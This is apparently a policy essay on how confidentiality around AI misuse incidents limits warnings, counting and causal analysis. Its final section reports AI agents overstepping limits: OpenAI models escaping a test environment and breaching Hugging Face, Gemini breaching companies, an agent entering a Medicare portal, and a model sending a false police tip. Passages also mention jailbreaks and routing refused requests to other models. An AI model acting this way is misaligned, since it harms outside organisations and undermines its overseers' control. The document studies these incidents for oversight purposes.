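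The missing product name is a bigger loss than the missing dates. In one break-in, the attackers used a flaw in a software vendor's product to take data from thousands of the vendor's customers. Those customers can't tell from the case study that they were affected. But Anthropic could not publicly name the product to warn them without also identifying the vendor, the victim of the break-in. The customers have to rely on the vendor to tell them.

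Anthropic withholds more about the biology cases, including the names of the institutions and countries and much of the technical detail. It has better reason to do so here, because it does not claim that the scientists meant any harm and says that identifying them could put them at risk. It did report that a search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This count gives officials some idea of scale without exposing a laboratory or teaching anyone a technique, and there is no obvious reason developers couldn't publish similar figures for extortion or fraud.

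Case studies also mix what the developer saw with what the attackers claimed. For example, the extortionists claimed they could remotely control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Anthropic labels this as a claim, but a hurried reader might miss the label. The victim's own investigators are best placed to check whether the claim is true.

### The dispute over the 2025 espionage report

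Anthropic had given defenders much less usable information a year earlier. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a hacking operation that the company had detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. CyberScoop reported that this was believed to be the first publicly known case of a state using AI this way in successful attacks.

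Many security practitioners were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said it contained no indicators of compromise and described techniques that were "all off-the-shelf", according to CyberScoop. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* also complained about the missing indicators and called the report "90% Flex 10% Value." The news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information but got no answer, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database.

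Beaumont also thought that existing defences would probably catch the tools involved. If he was right, a list of indicators would have blocked few further attacks. But indicators also let an organisation search its old logs for an attacker's address and discover that it was a victim, and they let outside researchers check the developer's description of the campaign. Without indicators, readers had to take Anthropic's word for how much of the work AI had done and who was behind it. This is the stronger half of the criticism, because Anthropic had an obvious interest in how people saw its technology.

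There is a case for withholding indicators, such as server addresses, for a while, because spies who see an address published know which server to abandon. Withholding all of them is harder to defend when the developer has already revealed in a public report that it found the spies.

The September 2026 report partly addresses the critics' objections, although Anthropic doesn't mention the critics. It includes indicators for several hacking cases, including that of the Russian espionage group that rebuilt its malware after each detection, so the company evidently doesn't regard state espionage as a reason to withhold all indicators. The report also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an AP story carried by WDBO. Anthropic concedes much of Beaumont's technical point, now saying that the attacks themselves are familiar and that AI has mainly cut the labour they require.

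### How OpenAI, Google and Microsoft compare

OpenAI tends to publish fewer cases at a time, but more often. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains seven named cases. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, which OpenAI published in June, describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that had tried to influence American arguments about technology. In August the company reported a fraud operation in the Cambodian town of Poipet, which TechRadar covered in *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. On October 8 it reported two more influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

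Frequent, small reports warn people sooner because a case doesn't have to wait for a large collection. Anthropic's long reports make it easier to see patterns across cases, such as an extortionist and a political hacker both relying on freely available attack software.

The companies' totals don't show whose models attract more misuse, because they count different things. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 "networks" disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025, while Anthropic's total of 832 cyber bans counts accounts. The Bangladeshi fake-news operation, for example, would count as one network but 29 accounts.

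OpenAI sometimes points to other companies' work for technical detail. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to help with phishing, and links them to groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity already tracked under their own names. Defenders can use those names to look for what the two companies have published about the groups. Someone had also reportedly sent phishing messages from the email address behind at least one of the ChatGPT accounts, which shows how a developer's account records and evidence from an attack can confirm each other.

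OpenAI's October 2026 report shows that a developer may see an unusual side of an influence operation. In most of the activity OpenAI saw in the Russian case, the operators were writing reports to an unknown superior on the campaign's progress rather than writing propaganda, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Such reports are useful evidence of what the operators planned, but people reporting to a boss have good reason to exaggerate their success. OpenAI says it shared information about both the Russian and Iranian cases with the relevant authorities. Its investigators also concluded that the local staff of the Russian operation's fake research centre did not know whom they were working for, so they were in a sense victims too.

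Unusually for an AI developer, Google owns an incident response firm, Mandiant, which investigated the Capital One breach. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on Mandiant's investigations, activity seen in Google's Gemini models and the group's own research. Google could therefore sometimes have both an attacker's prompts and the traces left on the victim's machines. But Mandiant's clients have the same legal concerns and fears as other victims, so Google can't simply publish the combined evidence. Google has issued these trackers roughly every three months since November 2025, and Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* lists a newer one that covers misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini.

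Microsoft appears in Anthropic's account as an investigator of attacks. In July 2026, it described CaptiveCrunch, a method of stealing data and delivering malware. Anthropic later reported that the Russian espionage group had used this method against hotel guests after breaking into companies that run hotel wifi, and that AI had helped to run the wider operation. A defender who has both reports can connect an attack on a hotel network to an operation run largely through AI agents, a connection that would be easy to miss with only one report.

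The public usually waits months for this information. A catalogue entry dates Anthropic's espionage report to November 13, 2025, about two months after the espionage was detected. Several delays were longer for the September 2026 report, which appeared roughly three months after Anthropic banned a surveillance vendor, four months after it banned several of the biology accounts, and five months after it observed the dating apps.

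Waiting to publish can improve the evidence. When the virology platform came back after the bans in May, Anthropic kept watching and learned that the chikungunya research had moved beyond a funding proposal. Authorities and affected AI developers had already received the findings, so the delay mostly affected everyone else. A five-month-old address may help a haulage company uncover an old break-in, but it is unlikely to help the company stop a new extortionist.

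### Contracts with testers and customers

Developers also invite outsiders to find weaknesses before misusers do. Some run bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws, and some bounties cover jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. Other outsiders test models by agreement, sometimes before release. If the terms include a nondisclosure agreement, whoever finds a weakness may be unable to tell anyone but the developer.

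Secrecy makes sense while a flaw is still unfixed. One extortionist that Anthropic investigated appeared to read bug-bounty submissions to prepare attacks. The same person claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. Attackers also target testers. The Russian-speaking extortionist broke into an AI vendor's test environment, then used the same approach against about 30 AI companies in four days.

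The argument for secrecy weakens once the developer has fixed the flaw, because a jailbreak that worked on one model may still work on another. Misusers already move between models when one refuses. The virology platform automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would reject. Zhipu, one of the labs accused of distillation, gave up on Anthropic's best-protected public model and switched to an older Claude model and a rival's, which its staff thought had weaker safeguards. A tester bound by an NDA with no end date could not warn that rival. The most important terms are therefore when the duty of silence ends and whether it covers the existence of a flaw or only the instructions for exploiting it. If testers could say that a type of jailbreak works without publishing the wording, other developers would know what to look for, at little risk.

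Some business contracts go further and require zero data retention, meaning the developer does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers and so has no record of what happened. The virology platform used such a service to hide what its users were asking, and after the May bans those users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. Anthropic concludes that it needs to retain at least some data to offer advanced biology capabilities safely.

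Ordinary customers have strong reasons not to want developers to keep their prompts, which can contain sensitive information. According to Anthropic's report, the Chinese developer Moonshot secretly passed some of its users' requests to Claude, and one engineer's requests contained working login details for several major companies. Requiring developers to keep every prompt would create a large store of secrets that intruders could steal.

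If the stolen key in the haulage case had belonged to a customer with zero data retention, the developer might have noticed an odd pattern of use and banned the key, but it would have had no prompts to show an investigator. The man's cover story, which other developers could learn from, would have been lost before any lawyer became involved.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer can investigate misuse only if the model runs on a service the developer can observe. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The prompts can then stay on the user's own computers, and the developer has no log to search, no account to ban and no way to know whether there is a victim to warn. If the user pays a company to run the model, that company may have some records, but it didn't train the model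 and may not be looking for misuse.

Misuse of locally run models is sometimes discovered because the same person also used a hosted one. A surveillance system in Mali writes its dossiers with models on local machines, and Anthropic discovered it because a consultant had used Claude to write the software. A Chinese military researcher connected targeting software, also built with Claude, to a model on an internal network. Anthropic could see how both people built their tools but not what the local models did afterwards. Someone who had used only a local model would not have appeared in Anthropic's records. Published case studies therefore under-represent misuse of local models by an unknown amount.

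It can also be hard to tell which model someone used. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly supplied a different model. It says that Moonshot and DeepSeek answered some of their own customers with Claude. One Moonshot customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, believed that Moonshot's Kimi model was analysing surveillance data about a particular person, but the request had gone to Claude. Investigators who relied on that customer's computer and receipts would have asked the wrong developer for the full record.

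If the man in the haulage case had used a downloaded model, the traces on the company's machines might be the only evidence of what the agent did, unless the police seized his computer. The response firm would hold those traces under its agreement with counsel, and no developer would have its own records to publish from.

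## What is lost when incidents stay private

Once the haulage case closes in private, outsiders can't use its facts to warn others, count cases, find causes or check safeguards. A warning loses its value first. If counsel released the file after two years, it would be too late to warn anyone, but a researcher could still count the case and an engineer could learn from it.

### Warnings that come too late

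Suppose ten companies fall victim to the same technique, and each picks one of ten response firms at random. An investigator who sees the technique once may think it's an oddity, but three cases look like a pattern. A given firm has only about a 7% chance of seeing three or more of the ten cases, while a shared pool would contain all ten.

This slightly overstates the problem, because one alert firm could be enough to spot the pattern. There is about a 60% chance that at least one of the ten firms sees three or more cases, but it would usually notice late. After five victims, the chance that any firm has seen three is still under 9%. A pool would have reached three cases with seven victims still to come. A firm that does spot the pattern may also have signed an NDA with each of the three clients.

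Real companies don't choose at random, since insurers steer them towards a short list of firms. This helps in one respect, because a firm that handled 30% of all cases would have a 62% chance of seeing at least three of the ten. The AI developer might see even more, since its logs could cover every case if all ten attackers used its model. But the developer often can't tell which attacks succeeded, and criminals who claim to be security testers are hard to distinguish from real ones.

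Early warnings can prevent harm when they reach the right person. In 2022 the FBI secretly got into the systems of Hive, a ransomware group that locked victims' files and demanded payment to unlock them. In Rev's *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript* (2023), the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, describes how agents saw the first stages of an attack on a university and gave it enough technical information to remove the intruders before they could deploy the ransomware.

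### Counting cases that nobody can match

Researchers can estimate the total number of incidents from two incomplete lists if they can tell which cases appear on both. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals in one catch and counting the marked ones in the next.

Suppose a response firm has records of 200 cases of AI-assisted extortion from one year, an insurer has records of 150, and 30 cases appear in both sets. The firm handled 30 of the insurer's 150 cases, or one in five. If it also handled one in five of all the cases that year, there were 1,000 cases in total. Together, the firm and the insurer have records of 320 different cases, so the other 680 are in neither set.

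Researchers often use this method to count people who would rather stay hidden. The bibliography of *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) includes studies of heroin users in Australia and of marijuana growers. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) explains that the method requires, among other things, a fixed group and a way to match identities across the sources. Extortion cases from one past year are a fixed group, apart from those that victims discover late. Matching is the main obstacle. Nobody can find the 30 shared cases if the firm files cases like the haulage one under client numbers, the insurer files them under policy numbers, and neither will reveal the companies' names. Researchers would then know only that the two sets contain between 200 and 350 different cases, and could not tell whether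 the total is 400 or 40,000.

The simple formula also assumes that appearing on one list makes a case no more likely to appear on the other. Insurers break this assumption when they send policyholders to response firms on their panels. If such referrals raised the overlap from 30 cases to 60, the formula would give 500 instead of 1,000 for the same number of attacks. An estimate from an insurer and a firm on its panel is therefore best read as a minimum. Poor record-keeping can cause the opposite error. If researchers recognised only 15 of the 30 shared cases, they would estimate 2,000.

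Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) ran into similar trouble in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* when they tried to work out whether AI-enabled attacks were causing more data breaches at financial companies with at least 1,000 employees. They used Verizon's yearly breach report, which pools anonymised cases from response firms, insurers, police and others. Recorded breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. But most of the sector's entries gave no company size, the organisations contributing data change from year to year, and no source recorded whether the attackers had used AI. Mengesha and colleagues rightly declined to say whether the problem was growing or shrinking.

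### How many victims report

The FBI's operation against the Hive ransomware group produced better evidence of under-reporting than surveys do, because the bureau could see the group's own control panel and didn't have to rely on victims who were willing to answer. The U.S. Department of Justice says the group targeted more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries. FBI Director Christopher Wray said at a January 2023 press conference that, over seven months inside Hive's systems, the bureau found that "only about 20% of Hive's victims reported potential issues to law enforcement". Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023) gives the same figure, and CBS News reports that the pattern has been consistent across multiple operations.

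The figure is approximate because Wray didn't explain how the bureau treated foreign victims who had told only their own police. Victims also didn't know then that reporting would help them, because the FBI couldn't advertise that it had the keys to unlock their files without alerting Hive. More might have come forward if they had known.

Officials probably learn that AI was involved in fewer than a fifth of AI misuse cases. A ransomware victim knows it has been attacked, but the haulage company would have to report the break-in and also know that an agent had carried it out. If a fifth of victims reported and a quarter of those knew about the AI, officials would hear of AI in 5% of cases. The quarter is invented, but any realistic value would put the total below a fifth. A developer could measure the gap much as the FBI did, by asking the police how many of the victims named in an attacker's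 prompts had reported.

People who lose money to fraud may report even less often. Mengesha and colleagues cite research based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which found that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. In 2025 the FBI's complaint centre received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. If the same share of these victims complained, there would be roughly 92,000 in total. That estimate is probably too high, because the average loss in these complaints was over $140,000, and people who lose that much have more reason to complain than someone who bought a diet pill that didn't work.

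The complaint centre's wider total has the same weakness. It logged 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, which SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right for the number of victims who encountered AI, since many never recognise a cloned voice or a fake video. It is less certain for the harm that AI caused, because a complaint can mention AI even if the fraud would have worked as well without it.

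### What incident databases built from press reports can show

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national AI incident database, told Bloomberg Government that the American government typically learns about AI failures when the media writes about them (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025). Researchers also depend on press coverage. The AI Incident Database, which relies on reports from volunteers, held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026. The OECD's monitor, which groups news articles automatically, held 9,218.

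Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into such a database as a funnel. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The database's editors or software must then pick up the report, and the event has to fit their definition. The haulage case passes the first stage and perhaps the second, since the investigator suspected an agent. It may fail at the third, because response firms often write no report, and it certainly fails at the fourth. If half the cases that reached each of these six stages passed it, fewer than 2% of all cases would enter the database.

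The incidents that do become public are unusual ones. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note in *From Incidents to Insights* that the press prefers surprising or controversial events, so a chatbot that insults a celebrity is far more likely to be recorded than an agent that steals from a haulage company. They also note that almost all reports submitted to the AI Incident Database are in English. The database depends heavily on a few volunteers as well. Agarwal and Nene (2025) found in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that four named people had submitted about half of its 657 incidents by May 2024. If one of them had stopped for a year, the database might have shown fewer incidents even if AI had become no safer.

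For AI misuse, the gap between these databases and other records is large. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 entries about deepfake investment scams in the AI Incident Database for 2025, compared with the FBI's 4,400 complaints of AI-related investment fraud. The counts aren't directly comparable, because one entry may cover a scam with thousands of victims. The 21 entries could represent anywhere from 23 victims to about 970,000, a range too wide to be useful for planning. For AI-enabled breaches of large financial companies, the same database had one matching entry for the year to October 2024 and two for the next, too few to show a trend.

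Press-based databases can also overcount. The OECD's software looks for related articles within four days of each other, so a story that returns to the news a month later may count as a second incident. It also picks up articles about general trends. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's database for a problem other than misuse, American cases in which chatbots had responded badly to people at risk of self-harm. They found 77 entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and trend stories.

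The nearly 50% rise in AI incidents that Bloomberg Government reported from the OECD's data for April to October 2025 is hard to interpret. Attacks may have risen, more people may have used AI, or editors may have wanted more stories about it. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, public interest raises the count, but familiarity lowers it much more, because repeated incidents such as deepfake scams get little coverage. If that is right, the databases will become less complete as AI misuse becomes more common. Developers' own figures don't solve the problem, because developers choose which cases to publish and their totals of banned accounts rise when they spend more on detection.

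Companies rarely disclose AI incidents in their filings to investors. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three public databases into 9,001 incidents and matched 1,901 of them to filings by US-listed companies that had supplied or used the AI system. The companies had reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%. All of these incidents were already public, so confidentiality can't explain much of the lack of disclosure. American law requires these filings to cover what matters to investors, and the harm from fraud mostly falls on other people. In most of the fraud cases, somebody had misused the company's system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The study leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which its databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

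Press-based databases can still show that a type of misuse exists, and they often preserve details that a complaint form would leave out. They also give a minimum count, since five documented cases of a particular fraud mean that at least five occurred. But the databases are a poor basis for saying that one kind of misuse is more common than another, or that misuse is rising.

### Why an attack worked, and what would have stopped it

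A single case rarely reveals a cause, because too many things go wrong at once. Investigators who could compare 20 cases like the haulage company's might find a cover story in all of them and an old password in only three. Jeanmarie argues for a central database because companies could look for a shared root cause once they saw several incidents together.

Agarwal and Nene compared two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and found only six fields in common: an identifier, a headline, a description, a date, and the system's developer and deployer. Neither database had enough detail to identify what had caused an incident. More press coverage wouldn't help much, because journalists seldom see the server logs or the prompts.

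Judging a safeguard takes even more information, because researchers need to know about the attacks that failed. Suppose criminals use AI agents to attack 100 hauliers, half of which require a second login code. The attackers break into five of the hauliers that require the code and 30 of those that don't, so the code has cut the risk of a break-in from 60% to 10%. The response firms' files, however, cover only the 35 break-ins. Researchers could learn from them that five victims used the code, but couldn't tell whether five is a lot without knowing how many hauliers use it and how many of those were attacked.

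Companies are most likely to keep an attack private when it fails. In Verizon's data for the year to October 2025, about 96% of the security incidents at large financial companies were confirmed data breaches. Intruders are unlikely to succeed that often. Mengesha and colleagues think it more likely that companies handled the other incidents themselves and never called in any of the outside firms that supply Verizon's data.

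Better records make it possible to calculate the rate of incidents as well as count them, as with self-driving cars. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 that caused injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. But they estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.4. The 2025 mileage is partly an extrapolation, but it would have to be far too high to reverse the result.

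Misuse can't be measured per attempt, as car crashes are measured per mile driven, because attackers don't disclose their attempts. If reported extortion cases doubled after a developer introduced a filter, the filter might have failed, or it might have stopped nine out of ten attempts while criminals made 20 times as many. Developers could reduce this uncertainty, but not remove it, by publishing how many attempts they catch.

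### Why companies share too little

Few specialists doubt that sharing would help. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance among priorities for AI security and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Lawyers' caution partly explains why companies don't share more, but sharing can fail even when there is no threat of a lawsuit.

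*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two companies that could each suffer a break-in. Each company chooses its security spending, x, to minimise its expected cost, P × L + x, where P is the probability of a break-in and L is the loss from one. Each extra dollar of spending lowers P, but by less than the one before. If the other company shares what it has learned, some of that company's spending lowers P as well.

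In the simplest version of the model, information from a partner protects a company as well as its own spending does. If two hauliers would each spend $100,000 on security without sharing, and each then shares half of what it learns, each can spend about $67,000 and get another $33,000 worth of protection from the other. Each is as safe as before and spends a third less. Gordon and colleagues prove that enforced sharing lowers each company's total expected cost under more general assumptions too.

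If the first haulier stops sharing while the second continues, the second gets nothing from its partner and goes back to spending $100,000. The first still gets half the benefit of that spending, so it can cut its own budget to $50,000, saving a further $17,000. The second haulier now gains nothing by sharing, so even the cost of an hour of a lawyer's time would be reason enough to stop. Gordon and colleagues conclude that if companies choose freely, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. Both then spend $100,000 again, although both would prefer the arrangement in which they both shared.

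In the model, sharing always saves money but doesn't always make companies safer, because they may cut their own security spending by more than the shared information replaces. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the probability of a break-in rises slightly, from about 0.185% to 0.194%, even though total costs fall.

When applied to AI misuse, the mechanism is most convincing for things that are expensive to produce, such as a developer's research into detecting malicious agents. It is less convincing for a simple warning. The haulage company has already paid for its investigation, and other hauliers would be unlikely to slash their security budgets because it told them about a cover story. Even so, as in the model, the company that shares bears the cost and others get most of the benefit. The model omits several drawbacks of sharing that would strengthen this effect. Gordon and colleagues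 mention worries about reputation and about helping competitors. An AI developer also faces the risk that a criminal whom a rival learns to block may come back to the developer that supplied the tip.

Early evidence was consistent with the model. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it had notified an information sharing and analysis centre, an industry body set up for the purpose. The survey is too old to describe current habits, and it doesn't show whether companies kept quiet because they were free riding, embarrassed or afraid of being sued.

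Gordon and colleagues propose charging each member of a sharing group for the losses that other members suffer, minus a fixed subsidy. A company would then care about its partners' break-ins as much as its own. But the group would have to know each member's potential losses and how well that member's defences work, and companies that won't share an intruder's address are unlikely to share that information. Gordon and colleagues also suggest subsidies for sharing, government-backed insurance and regulation, but they don't test any of these.

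### When secrecy is justified

The best evidence for secrecy comes from the case of the Hive ransomware group. The FBI secretly watched the group for seven months, and Wray said the bureau offered decryption keys to over 1,300 victims and prevented at least $130 million in ransom payments. If one of those victims had published what it knew about the operation, Hive could have changed its systems, which would have ended the supply of keys. Wray thanked victims and companies for keeping the operation secret. But the FBI privately told the people who could use the information, and it told the public once it had seized the group's servers. An NDA in a haulage case may keep the information from both the people who could use it and the public.

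Another worry is that publicity creates copycats. Some criminals certainly study what defenders write, like the extortionist who seemed to be reading bug-bounty submissions. It is much harder to tell how many attacks a public report causes, because criminals rarely say what they learned from. Criminals can also copy an attack without reading about it. Wray described Hive, for example, as a service in which skilled developers supplied their tools to less sophisticated criminals. Ben Colman, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, told Bloomberg Government that when organisations hide breaches, the attackers are "the only ones that know". He sells protection against such attacks, but his argument is reasonable for techniques already in circulation.

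Whether to publish a dangerous detail should depend on how quickly defenders can use it. A haulage company can change an old password the day it reads a warning, so hiding the weakness mostly helps the next attacker. Defenders can do less about a flaw in widely used software until the vendor has a fix, so there is more reason to withhold the details until then. A description of how to make a virus more contagious could help an attacker long before anyone could develop and distribute a vaccine, so there is a strong case for keeping such methods secret indefinitely. That case doesn't extend to simple counts, such as Anthropic's published count of biology research efforts.

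Publicity can harm victims. A report about a haulage company with 400 employees that lost its payroll files one weekend in March would identify the company to every competitor in the region, even without its name. Gordon and colleagues cite research showing that some breaches significantly reduce a company's market value. Staff whose bank details the man copied could face a second round of fraud if the incident were publicised. These are good reasons to remove names and make details less specific, but removing too much makes it impossible to match cases across lists. A trusted body that sees the names without publishing them is one way to protect the haulier's privacy and still produce a reliable count.

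The lawyers' worry about candour extends to incident reports. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told Bloomberg Government that reporting AI incidents could expose companies to litigation and that broad requirements might produce a lot of useless information. Jeanmarie replied that reporting lowers the legal risk, because a company that takes part and fixes its problems can show that it acted reasonably. She may be right about companies that fix their problems. But if a company reported a weak gateway in January and still hadn't fixed it when the man arrived in June, opposing counsel would ask for that report first.

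## What AI developers' disclosures in 2026 revealed

Between July and October 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems or otherwise interfered with them. No one had asked the agents to do this, so the incidents were not misuse. They are still relevant to secrecy because each was private at first, with most of the facts in one company's logs, and later became public. They show how long outsiders wait for publication and what they gain from it, which is hard to learn from misuse cases that stay confidential.

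### The Hugging Face breach, one announcement at a time

The victim, Hugging Face, was the first to disclose the breach. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and said it had told law enforcement. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data. It did not know which model was behind the attack, but suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted one that anybody could download. Both possibilities imply a human attacker, so for five days the best public account made the breach look like AI misuse, and correcting that impression required the developer's records.

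Hugging Face also reported a problem that could affect any victim of an AI-assisted attack. When its staff gave the intruder's commands to commercial AI models for analysis, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to a downloadable model on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Other security teams could immediately prepare such a model for future attacks without knowing who the attacker was.

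On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a group of its own models, which had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later explained that it began investigating on July 19 after a security alert on its own network, and that staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, wrote instead that OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face informed it several weeks later. The "several weeks" can't be right, since OpenAI's announcement came ten days after its models first got into Hugging Face's servers. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed people who said OpenAI took about a week to notice, by which time Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it. That timing fits OpenAI's dates. OpenAI's logs would probably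 have led it to Hugging Face anyway, but the public notice gave its investigators a description of the break-in to compare with the logs.

The July 21 statement omitted many details. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more information and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that the chief executive, Clement Delangue, had asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. By the end of July, Hugging Face had published a post-mortem, 23 pages long according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI had added an update naming the software product through which its models had reached the internet. OpenAI also disclosed that the models had used four accounts on other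 companies' services. The full technical report came out on August 26, more than six weeks after the break-in began.

OpenAI's account of the breach improved with time. In July, it said all the evidence suggested that the models were trying to get the answers to their test. By August, it had found that many of them already had an answer and kept going because they misunderstood how the test would be marked. The August account also disclosed that one of OpenAI's internal teams had seen an agent getting on to the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the breach, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what was happening. Breach counsel would have fought to keep that admission out of any document, but anyone trying to prevent a similar breach needs to know that there was a warning and that it had no effect.

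### What the outside investigators agreed not to examine

OpenAI let three outside researchers check part of its account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's premises. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of a model, worth about $400,000 by their estimate, for their analysis.

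Their access was generous in some ways. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and OpenAI invited them back twice when earlier batches of data proved incomplete.

The terms restricted the scope of the investigation much more than the researchers' access. OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, or the quality of the company's investigation and repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text. In return, they could describe the terms and state whether the removals mattered to their conclusions. They reported that OpenAI had cut some context about how the main model was trained and used.

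Another limit was the amount of material, which Wijk and colleagues could not read in full. They relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught these agents making errors and warned that they might not have noticed if the agents had misled them on purpose.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had said almost nothing about OpenAI's organisational failures. This is a fair criticism of the investigation's terms. Outsiders now have independent evidence of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of why nobody stopped them in May. An investigation of the haulage case on the same terms could describe everything the man's agent did over the weekend, but could not establish whether the developer's filters should have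 caught his cover story or whether Tuesday was too late to ban him.

### Other developers come forward

In late July, Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached outside systems during its tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular regarded the breaches as one issue, but the four developers disclosed them separately, with Google last. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini models got into three companies' servers in May because of an apparently misconfigured test, and reportedly took no information.

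Irregular was in a similar position to a response firm that sees one technique at several clients. It knew about the pattern weeks before the public could identify it. Unlike such a firm, Irregular told all four developers, so each could act. Anyone who read only one developer's announcement could easily have taken the breach for an isolated mistake.

OpenAI found another case when it reviewed billions of its old test and training runs. In June, an agent researching medical spending had broken into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no sign that it had read patients' records. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website, and that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.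 Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the visa model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load.

One company's candour may have encouraged others to disclose, but reporters also prompted disclosures. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that by mid-September Google was one of the only leading developers that had not disclosed a security lapse, which made its silence conspicuous. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says Google told the public only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Mission Local credits Reuters with linking OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which had not been public before. California officials said even the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, so much of what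 the public learned depended on what companies volunteered and what journalists found.

The announcement dates are also a poor guide to when the agents misbehaved. The Gemini breaches and the German hijacking happened in May, the Medicare breach in June, and the false police tip in July. A database that dated these incidents by news coverage would show a surge in September and October.

### How long each step took

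Hoefer points out that several timelines run at once in these cases. The table separates how long a developer took to find out about an incident from how long it then took to tell anyone. The Medicare dates are in Australian time and come mostly from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out day by day.

| Incident | Event | Developer finds out | Affected party hears from developer | Public hears |
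|---|---|---|---|---|
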